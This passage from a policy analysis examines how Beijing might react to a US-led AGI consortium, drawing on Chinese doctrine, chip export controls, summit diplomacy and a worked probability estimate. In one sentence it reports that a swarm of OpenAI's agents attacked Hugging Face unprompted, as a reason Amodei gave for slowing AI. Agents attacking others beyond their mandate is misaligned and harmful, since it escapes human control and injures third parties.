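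It could also lead to conflict, which would be worse than racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States has to keep up with China but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the danger depends on what Beijing thinks the lead is for. Beijing would have more room for caution if it believed that America would not use AI to interfere in other countries, but it might cut corners on safety or even go to war if it saw a threat to the Party's power at home.

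A trailing China might also compete in other areas. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted its ability to control the most advanced models, it might put good-enough AI into factories and the military and try to obstruct the American advantage. In that case, the lead would discourage China from racing to AGI without making it more cooperative.

There is little evidence on whether a lead in AI makes China willing to bargain. NDTV notes that the United States had a comfortable lead when the two governments held AI talks in May 2024. They planned new talks for September 2026, when the gap was smaller and China had gained leverage from its control of rare earths. This fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that engagement works best from a large lead, but two rounds of talks are weak evidence, and much else had changed between them.

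In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to an AI deal that leaves it permanently second. He still wants the United States to be ready to use threats, but as a means to a mutual deal. This is probably the most plausible form of the deterrence argument, because the limits China would accept would bind the other side too.

### National effort and coalition-building

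A consortium might change little about China's own programme but still affect its diplomacy. The supply of advanced chips limits how much Chinese laboratories can speed up. In a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's chips provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China could spend heavily on a crash programme and still have to wait years for the hardware.

A shortage of advanced chips wouldn't stop China from building a coalition through diplomacy, and countries excluded from a consortium would have a reason to listen to Chinese diplomats. China and the United States already respond to each other's offers abroad. NDTV reports that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government.

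WAICO may be another example. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describes China's proposal for it on 26 July 2025 as a response to an American government publicly committed to winning the AI race, and as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes (NIPP, 2026). The White House had published its AI Action Plan only three days earlier, which is too little time to design an international organisation. But the two institutes dated from 2023, early enough for Chinese officials to have wanted an equivalent.

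This suggests a consortium is more likely to affect rung 3 of the response scale than rung 2. Rung 4 is harder for China because a coalition with real obligations would probably require it to share computing power, which its own laboratories are short of.

### Amodei's position in late 2026

Amodei now wants something from China that his 2024 strategy left until after the democracies had won. In June 2026 he still framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He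 proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

In the third step, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the two sides might ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei wants any agreement to have strong verification unless it is so limited that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

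He still assumes that democracies will lead. Bauschard reports that he says in the essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and NDTV quotes him as wanting that lead to be "as large as possible". To widen it, he would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but his own company puts the American lead at only six to nine months. He therefore needs either a larger lead or China's agreement, and his methods for extending the lead make agreement less likely. Chinese critics noticed this conflict at once. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of seeking cooperation while trying to slow China down.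 The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States sought technological hegemony. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but also said that all parties should work together on AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The conflict would be milder if ChinaTalk is right that slower progress at the American frontier would also slow the laboratories trailing it. The democracies could then slow down more than their current lead suggests they can, without an agreement and perhaps without tighter controls.

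Amodei published a second part on 30 November 2026. Lifland quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and notes that he mentions international coordination only sparingly. So Amodei does call for global cooperation, but he gives it lower priority than keeping authoritarian states from building AI first.

### What each view predicts

The three views predict different Chinese responses to a consortium, shown in the table below. A mixed view is also possible, with the last column correct for rung 2 and the "provokes" column correct for rung 3.

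| Rung | Consortium provokes China | Consortium deters China | Consortium changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protest | Loud, with countermeasures soon after | Loud at first, then offers to negotiate | The usual objections to American policy |
| 2. Faster national effort | Spending and training rise well above earlier plans | China slows its push for AGI or turns to applications | China keeps to its plans, as far as chips allow |
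| 3. Governance organisation | China recruits harder and seeks more powers for WAICO | China puts less into WAICO and seeks a deal with the consortium | WAICO grows much as it would have anyway |
| 4. Technology-sharing coalition with obligations | China offers chips and models in return for loyalty | Potential partners prefer the consortium's offer | China sells widely but asks for few commitments |
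| 5. Joint AGI project | Possible if partners can contribute something useful | None | None, since China prefers to keep control |

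## What Beijing says about exclusive technology groupings

China would probably protest against a consortium whether the consortium provoked it, deterred it or had little effect. Chinese officials have said much the same thing about closed technology groups since at least 2023, so a protest would be informative only if it went further than their usual statements.

### Four stock phrases

Chinese officials use several stock phrases to criticize exclusive technology groupings. A "small circle" is a group of countries that decides among its members matters that Beijing thinks concern everyone. Beijing predicts that the result will be "bloc confrontation", a world split into hostile camps as in the Cold War. "Small yard, high fence" was originally an American phrase, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used to describe export controls that were strict but covered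 few technologies. Chinese officials now repeat it as a criticism.

China describes its diplomacy as "partnership, not alliance." It seeks close ties with many countries but has committed to defend only North Korea, under a 1961 treaty. The phrase is about military pacts, though read broadly it would also rule out a rival bloc whose members had obligations to Beijing. It doesn't appear in China's two main texts on AI governance or in Xi Jinping's 2026 speech on AI, and those texts contain no promise to avoid a technology bloc.

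### The doctrine in five documents

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and calls for all countries, whatever their social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. Xi announced the initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

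China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within days, with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), and to a UN panel two years later, as its *Contribution by China* (2025). International Business Times reported that the ministry's original statement came a day after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. Officials could hardly have drafted the Initiative in a day, but they had had plenty of time to form the complaint since Washington imposed its first broad chip controls a year earlier.

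Read strictly, the words "to obstruct" mean that China objects only to groups that hold others back, not to every group that excludes it. A consortium that pooled its members' work and left China's chip supply alone might just escape that objection. Forethought's embargo on outsiders that keep training frontier models and Amodei's chip restrictions would not.

Four more texts followed. The ministry published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on the day Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO. In June 2026 the State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on world affairs in general. Xi delivered the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after WAICO was founded. Five days later the ministry released *China's Position Paper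 on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China had submitted to a UN body on the security of information technology.

| Document | Complaint about exclusion | Role for the UN | Offer to developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Exclusive groups that obstruct others' AI | Discussions on a new international institution | A bigger voice, and help in catching up |
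| Action Plan, July 2025 | None about groups; asks for fewer technology barriers | "Main channel" | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training |
| White paper, June 2026 | Cliques, bloc politics, closed and parallel systems | Central | More say in global institutions |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Overstretched national security | "Important role" | Training places, cooperation centres, a weather-warning system |
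| Position paper, July 2026 | "Small-circle governance" | The venue where China submitted it | A right to choose their own digital path |

The white paper contains the harshest language. Xinhua's Spanish translation, *Libro Blanco sobre Gobernanza Global del Gobierno Chino* (2026), accuses some countries of forming small groups and cliques, carving out spheres of influence and becoming the greatest source of chaos in the world. It also accuses them of stretching the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) highlighted the paper's line against "divisive bloc confrontation". The position paper is shorter and more direct, stating that "international governance should not be replaced by small-circle governance" (quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed*, 2026).

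By contrast, the Action Plan contains no complaint about blocs, and Li's speech that day was fairly gentle. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies (Dzodin, 2025, *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*). Xi didn't mention small circles either. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Both men were recruiting for WAICO, which probably explains their restraint.

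China's wording on the UN has varied too. In June 2026 a senior planning official, Zhou Haibing, still called it the main channel for governing AI, and Wang reports in *The white paper making China's case for new rules* that the white paper gives it a "central" role. A month later, just after WAICO was founded, Xi spoke of the UN's "important role". This could be a quiet demotion of the UN, but one adjective in a translated speech is weak evidence.

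Beijing accepts some restrictions on the flow of technology and disagrees with Washington largely over how far they should go. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, which concedes that some restrictions are legitimate, and in the Action Plan China asks for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

### Replies to Pax Silica

The sharpest reply to Pax Silica came from state media in August 2026, after Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries to choose between the American and Chinese groupings. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, gathered Chinese experts' reactions for the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" and of "geopolitical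 containment", and called the effort futile. Hu Qimu, of a forum on the digital economy, argued that the American effort would raise supply-chain costs and that American AI companies need industrial customers, which China has in abundance.

It's not obvious why the effort should alarm anyone if it is futile. The two claims fit together better as a message to third countries that joining the American side would be both wrong and a bad bet. But the claims came from experts in a newspaper, who could be blunter than a diplomat.

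The Foreign Ministry has been milder. On 5 June, a reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning about Western predictions of bloc confrontation in AI. She answered that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" and listed China's own proposals, including WAICO (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

On 16 November another reporter asked her whether the San Francisco Declaration might affect Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that week. VOA reports that she opposed closed groupings and said that AI should benefit all humanity, that countries should not be divided along ideological lines, and that the two governments were still in contact about the meeting. VOA does not report any threat of retaliation. Her complaint, which VOA paraphrases, is recognisably the one from the 2023 Initiative.

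Pax Silica had grown and was adding a text on security, but China responded with the same objection it had published two years before the coalition existed. This supports the view that a consortium would change little, at least on rung 1. But China had reason to mute its criticism because it was about to host Trump, and the declaration was too loose to give it much to be angry about. China might well respond differently to a real consortium.

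### Whether the doctrine predicts behaviour

The doctrine is useful to Beijing whether or not Beijing believes it. It lets China protest on behalf of every excluded country instead of just itself, and take the argument to the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds that the argument has real appeal, since many of those countries have long resented rules that richer ones wrote. But it also notes that the white paper came with no major new money, and questions whether China will pay for the influence it wants.

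Xi partly answered this in a speech a month later, promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and multinational groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so the training averages about seven places per country per year, which will win some goodwill but not secure any country's loyalty.

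Hope (2026), in *White Paper Promotes New World Order*, describes Chinese white papers as "principally exercises in persuasion" and calls Beijing's denials that it wants a new international order a red herring. Chatham House takes the denials much more seriously and thinks Beijing wants to change the principles of the existing system. They disagree mostly about China's aims. Both expect China to work gradually and largely through existing institutions, which Hope attributes to the difficulty of starting afresh and the risk of putting off countries whose support China needs. Neither account suggests that China's next step would be a bloc with binding obligations.

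China's conduct has roughly matched the doctrine so far. It has protested, and it has founded an organisation whose members can also belong to Pax Silica, as ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) points out. But China might have done the same even if it cared nothing for the doctrine, because its chip shortage leaves it little to offer in exchange for loyalty. A better test would be a case where China had to give something up to follow the doctrine.

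Open models may provide one. Xi encourages open source in his speech, but some contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, mention reports or speculation that China might restrict its models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Xi isn't ready to give up open source, even though rising training costs and safety risks both give him reason to. Restricting the models for everyone would fit the doctrine, since Xi also wants AI kept under human control. If China closed its models to Americans but kept supplying WAICO members, it would be doing what it accuses Washington of doing.

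In its position paper, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, China says countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and may "independently choose their paths" in technology. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents this as a new principle that builds on its older one of cyber sovereignty. The principle suggests another test, which is whether Beijing ever tells a partner to stop buying American chips. Doing so would plainly break the principle and move Beijing to rung 4 of the response scale.

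Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, expects that Beijing will not live up to its frequent praise of cultural diversity in Taiwan's case. Taiwan is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. She is probably right, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat Brazil or Kenya.

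### The charge of inconsistency

China is easy to criticise under its own doctrine. In 2023 it wanted countries to discuss a new AI institution within the UN. On a single day in July 2025, it called the UN the main channel and proposed an organisation of its own. Hope notes that the white paper twice rejects any need to "set up a new kitchen", a Chinese idiom for starting from scratch. WAICO opened in Shanghai a month after that paper. Hope also lists other governance bodies that China wants to host, including one for mediation and one for data.

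Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries onto China's AI chips, software and models. State media invited the comparison with small circles by headlining a report *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (CGTN, 2026). One expert in it, Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme, said she very much hoped to be invited to take part, since the work was so far mainly between countries.

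Beijing says that anyone may join the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that China welcomed all parties to it (Zhao 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*), and at the same event Zhou Haibing rejected "closed and exclusive development models". China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* likewise describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states. It also summarises a Chinese institute's comparison, which associates WAICO with multilateral governance and the G7's AI process with exclusive rule-making. Even so, the institute thinks the two sides could work together on some issues, such as the risk from models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

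The offer of membership to "all sovereign states" is a good answer to the charge of exclusion. It is weaker against the charge that China has bypassed the UN, and it doesn't address who controls the organisation. States that join later enter an organisation whose founding agreement others have already signed, based in a city the host government chose. The offer also leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state.

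Beijing defends WAICO by pointing to its open membership, so it would find it harder to dismiss a consortium as a small circle if that consortium offered China later membership, as Forethought proposes. China could fairly reply that WAICO, unlike Forethought's project, does not require anyone to stop training frontier models or accept an American majority.

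## Whether Beijing already sees American AI policy as containment

If Chinese leaders are already sure that Washington wants to stop China's rise, they would learn little about American intentions from a consortium. The best evidence of what they believe is their response to American controls on AI chips, which have hurt China for four years.

### Four years of chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department in effect barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines to make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, attributes them partly to the idea that one country can slow another's AI by limiting its access to computing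 power. Guarding a few military technologies would not require the largest possible lead, so Beijing had some grounds for calling the policy containment.

| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | Controls on more types of chip | Export permits for graphite, announced three days later |
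| December 2024 | Wider controls and more blacklisted companies | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule, covering chip exports worldwide | Protest |
| April to July 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, then a reversal | Regulators question Nvidia about the chip's security |
| From December 2025 | Permission to sell the better H200 chip under licence | Few orders |
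| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in third countries | Threat of countermeasures |

China's responses generally became harsher until Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. Beijing suspended the minerals ban the following month. Trade retaliation, like sabotage, falls outside the five-rung scale. China also took all these steps alone, without asking other countries to join.

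The AI diffusion rule, issued in the Biden administration's last days, was the American measure most like a consortium. It sorted countries into three groups: 18 close partners that could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group that could buy a limited number, and countries such as China that could buy none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But on the same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, so Beijing had little reason to see the withdrawal as friendly.

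Chip sales have not reassured Beijing much either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence and that Chinese orders were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which made even a sale look like a form of control. China may simply have been protecting Huawei's market, though it could also have been resisting American control.

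The newest control covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

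The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Both numbers are far below the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in the clusters that train leading models. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

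The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely places for smuggling. It covers Singapore even though Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration within a day of the rule's release.

Beijing responded very differently to the two announcements. On 16 November, Mao Ning answered the declaration with the usual objection to closed groupings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that on 17 November the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". In June, when Washington moved to close an earlier chip loophole, the ministry urged it to stop, but the brief statement carried in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*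 (2026) contained no threat.

Beijing threatened retaliation when one country issued a rule that would deprive China of computing power, but only complained when ten countries signed a declaration that took nothing away from it. If it judged a consortium the same way, an embargo would alarm it more than the list of members. But these are only two events, and a consortium that could build AGI would threaten China much more than the declaration did.

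### How firmly Beijing holds the view

Xi stated this view most directly on 6 March 2023, five months after the first broad export controls, when he told business delegates to China's political advisory body that Western countries, led by the United States, were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, dismissed American talk of guardrails for the relationship, saying it meant that China should not respond when attacked.

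Xi was speaking to a Chinese audience, so the remark is better evidence of his beliefs than a protest to foreigners would be. However, state media published it, and blaming outsiders is useful to a leader whose economy is struggling. He was also describing pressure on China's development as a whole, not specifically on AI.

Chinese suspicion of American containment long predates the chip controls. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), written with the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal, Wang Jisi of Peking University described a strong Chinese belief that Washington would try to keep rising powers from achieving their goals. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of the Chinese public, 52% said the United States was trying to prevent China from becoming an equal power, and 29% said it accepted that China would become one. The survey is old, and ordinary people don't make AI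 policy, but both sources suggest that the chip controls confirmed a belief many Chinese people already held.

Chinese scholars commenting on the latest rule seldom deny that Washington wants to hold China back, but they qualify the claim, mostly by pointing to divisions in the American government. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University calls the policy containment but says domestic pressure and power struggles between departments drive it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington made up its mind, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

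They have good evidence for this. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which the law firm WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split, in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China adviser to President Biden, attributes the rule to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. (He was back in his job within two weeks, with Trump's help.)

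Zhu Feng of Nanjing University is less hopeful. He told The Straits Times that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

A Chinese official who had attributed earlier controls to infighting would find it much harder to explain a consortium that way. A president or a single department can impose a chip rule hastily, but a consortium would need money from Congress, cooperation between rival agencies and the consent of several foreign governments, probably over years.

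Beijing may also be less certain about American aims for AGI than about containment in general. A 2025 Cairo Review essay argues that Chinese officials certainly know the American theory that the first country to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications. They have had more time to do so since then. Still, Chinese leaders could have long believed that Washington wanted to slow their economy without believing that it was trying to build a decisive weapon, and a consortium might convince them that it was.

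### What a consortium would add to the suspicion

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a consortium might change a suspicious government's mind. Suppose an America that seeks dominance would form a consortium with probability 0.9, and an America that seeks only security would do so with probability 0.6. If Beijing starts out 80% sure that America seeks dominance, its estimate after the launch should be:

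(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 / 0.84 ≈ 0.86

The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Chinese estimate that America seeks dominance | Estimate after the launch | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If Beijing is already nearly certain that American AI policy is containment, an allied consortium would barely change its estimate. The "changes little" view is then correct about Beijing's beliefs, but Beijing's behaviour can still change if it is close to a threshold for acting.

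In the earlier assurance game, China held back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other side would too. If China expects restraint only from an America that seeks security, it will race once it puts the chance that America seeks dominance above one-third. The launch therefore moves China from restraint to racing if its estimate beforehand was 0.30, but doesn't change its choice if the estimate was 0.80, because it was already racing.

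But Beijing's other decisions can have higher thresholds than the decision to race. Suppose China would cut off mineral exports, at great cost to its own trade, only if it were 85% sure that America sought dominance. The move from 80% to 86% would then be enough to trigger the cutoff. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure goes further, which sounds like a threshold of this kind.

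The consortium's design also affects Beijing's estimate of American motives. The launch multiplies the odds that America seeks dominance by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1. Now suppose a dominance-seeking America would both launch the consortium and embargo China with probability 0.8, and a security-seeking America would do both with probability 0.2. A consortium with an embargo would then multiply the original odds by 4, to 16 to 1, and leave Beijing 94% sure that America seeks dominance.

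This calculation depends on Beijing judging evidence fairly. If it saw chip bans as proof of containment and chip sales as a trap, no American choice would reassure it, and designing a consortium to look harmless would achieve little.

### Whether pressure has sped China up

Chinese commentators often say that the controls have backfired. Zhang's commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (2026), cites an Associated Press report that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in China. Trump made a similar point on 20 November, when he said that if America did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

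The figures support a weaker claim:

| Measure | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| State chip investment fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, then 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Chips made in China, by official count | 202 billion in 2019, then 359 billion in 2021 | 324 billion in 2022, then 451 billion in 2024 |
| Self-reliance goals | 70% of core components and materials from domestic suppliers by 2025 (set in 2015) | "Extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies (Communist Party, October 2025) |

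The second round of the fund was 47% larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, and it was roughly 15% larger than that. But two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the second was itself probably a reaction to American pressure. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, months before the fund raised the money. No period of recent Chinese chip policy is free of American influence, so there is no clean baseline for comparison.

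Chip output followed the opposite pattern from funding, growing by 78% in the two years to 2021 but by only 26% in the next three. A worldwide slump in chip demand explains part of the slowdown. The official count also gives a one-cent toy chip the same weight as an AI processor, so it provides almost no information about the chips that matter for AGI.

China's goals changed more in tone than in direction, since its 2021 five-year plan already treated technological self-reliance as a strategic foundation for national development. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy inferior domestic chips, which helps companies like Huawei.

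The new rule could speed up China's chip industry while slowing its AI laboratories. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. If China lost all of that, its other sources would have to grow by about two-thirds to fill the gap. The actual loss should be smaller, since the rule allows licences and small rentals, and enforcement may be patchy. But a consortium that imposed similar limits would probably also bring Chinese chipmakers more money and customers while leaving Chinese laboratories with fewer chips in the meantime.

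### The talks of autumn 2026

Beijing has agreed to more talks with Washington on AI, which one might not expect if it thought American hostility was fixed. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

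The channel may not be operating yet. In CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. Six weeks later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that communication still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. The later report is more convincing because Reuters spoke to people who had been briefed on the preparations.

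Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco Declaration. The remote-access rule took effect that same day, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records. The American account of the summit goes further than the Chinese one:

| Subject | What both governments have said | What only American officials have said |
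|---|---|---|
| AI cooperation | They will cooperate more | They will set up "joint guardrails" |
| Human control | Humans should stay in control of AI | No major military operation should begin without a human involved |

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version of Xi's words, which was that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could cover military operations but doesn't mention them. The clearest precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Extending the principle to every major military action would be a real advance, but neither government has explained how it would work or who would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent himself said it would not affect the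 competition for AI supremacy.

The talks are therefore weak evidence that Beijing trusts Washington. A government that expected containment would still have good reasons to talk, such as delaying the next round of export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that China needs to stop the controls from escalating and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

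They are better evidence that Beijing thinks American policy could still get worse, or be kept from getting worse. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended the pause on its minerals ban until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It would probably not have kept the ban in reserve if it believed that Washington was already doing its worst. Beijing already seems to see American AI policy as containment, but to think its severity is negotiable. A consortium could convince Beijing that it is not.

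## Chinese reactions to proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI

An American AGI project would threaten China with something new, unlike chip controls, which take something away from it. Since November 2024 Americans have published several plans that raise this threat or try to reduce it, including the commission's Manhattan-style programme, *Superintelligence Strategy*, the White House's AI Action Plan, the Genesis Mission for scientific research, and calls in 2026 to slow down the most advanced AI. Chinese officials mostly showed no alarm and did not call for a matching project, though we would expect both if talk of an American AGI project provoked China.

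### From the commission to the Genesis Mission

The U.S. commission that recommended a Manhattan Project-style program for AGI gave Beijing few details to respond to. Martina and Tong noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024) that the commission offered no specific investment strategies. Congress was also free to ignore its recommendations. Chinese state media attacked the report as a whole, but no senior Chinese official is known to have replied to the AGI recommendation.

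Two months later, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He called unchecked competition a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger, and said that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, interprets his remarks as a sign of heightened concern. Ding is one of the Communist Party's top seven leaders and heads its Central Science and Technology Commission, so he would probably have a large say in any Chinese crash programme. But he spoke the day after Trump returned to office, and there were plenty of reasons besides the US commission's report to worry about a race.

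Concordia AI also describes a December 2024 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities. The essay listed developing more slowly than other countries among AI's dangers to national security, but it proposed an international AI institution under the UN rather than a crash programme.

It is unclear how Chinese strategists received *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote it, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai four months later, and Xinhua quoted his praise for the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models (Thome 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). His hosts evidently didn't treat him as an enemy, but a former head of Google would be useful to them regardless of what he had written.

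The most direct Chinese discussion of the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission is by Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Lu sees the Action Plan and the orders issued with it as combining a push for breakthroughs with export controls that keep rivals a generation behind. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, explicitly comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It puts frontier models into national research on energy, materials, climate and the life sciences. Lu gives the mission only one sentence, although it is the closest the US government has come to the commission's idea.

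Lu thinks the American path has strengths but relies too heavily on a few companies and one technical approach. He argues that AGI is a strategic matter that markets cannot handle alone, which could become an argument for a Chinese state project. But he wants the state to support many technical approaches rather than choose one for the market. He finds neither country's path simply better.

### The American calls to slow down

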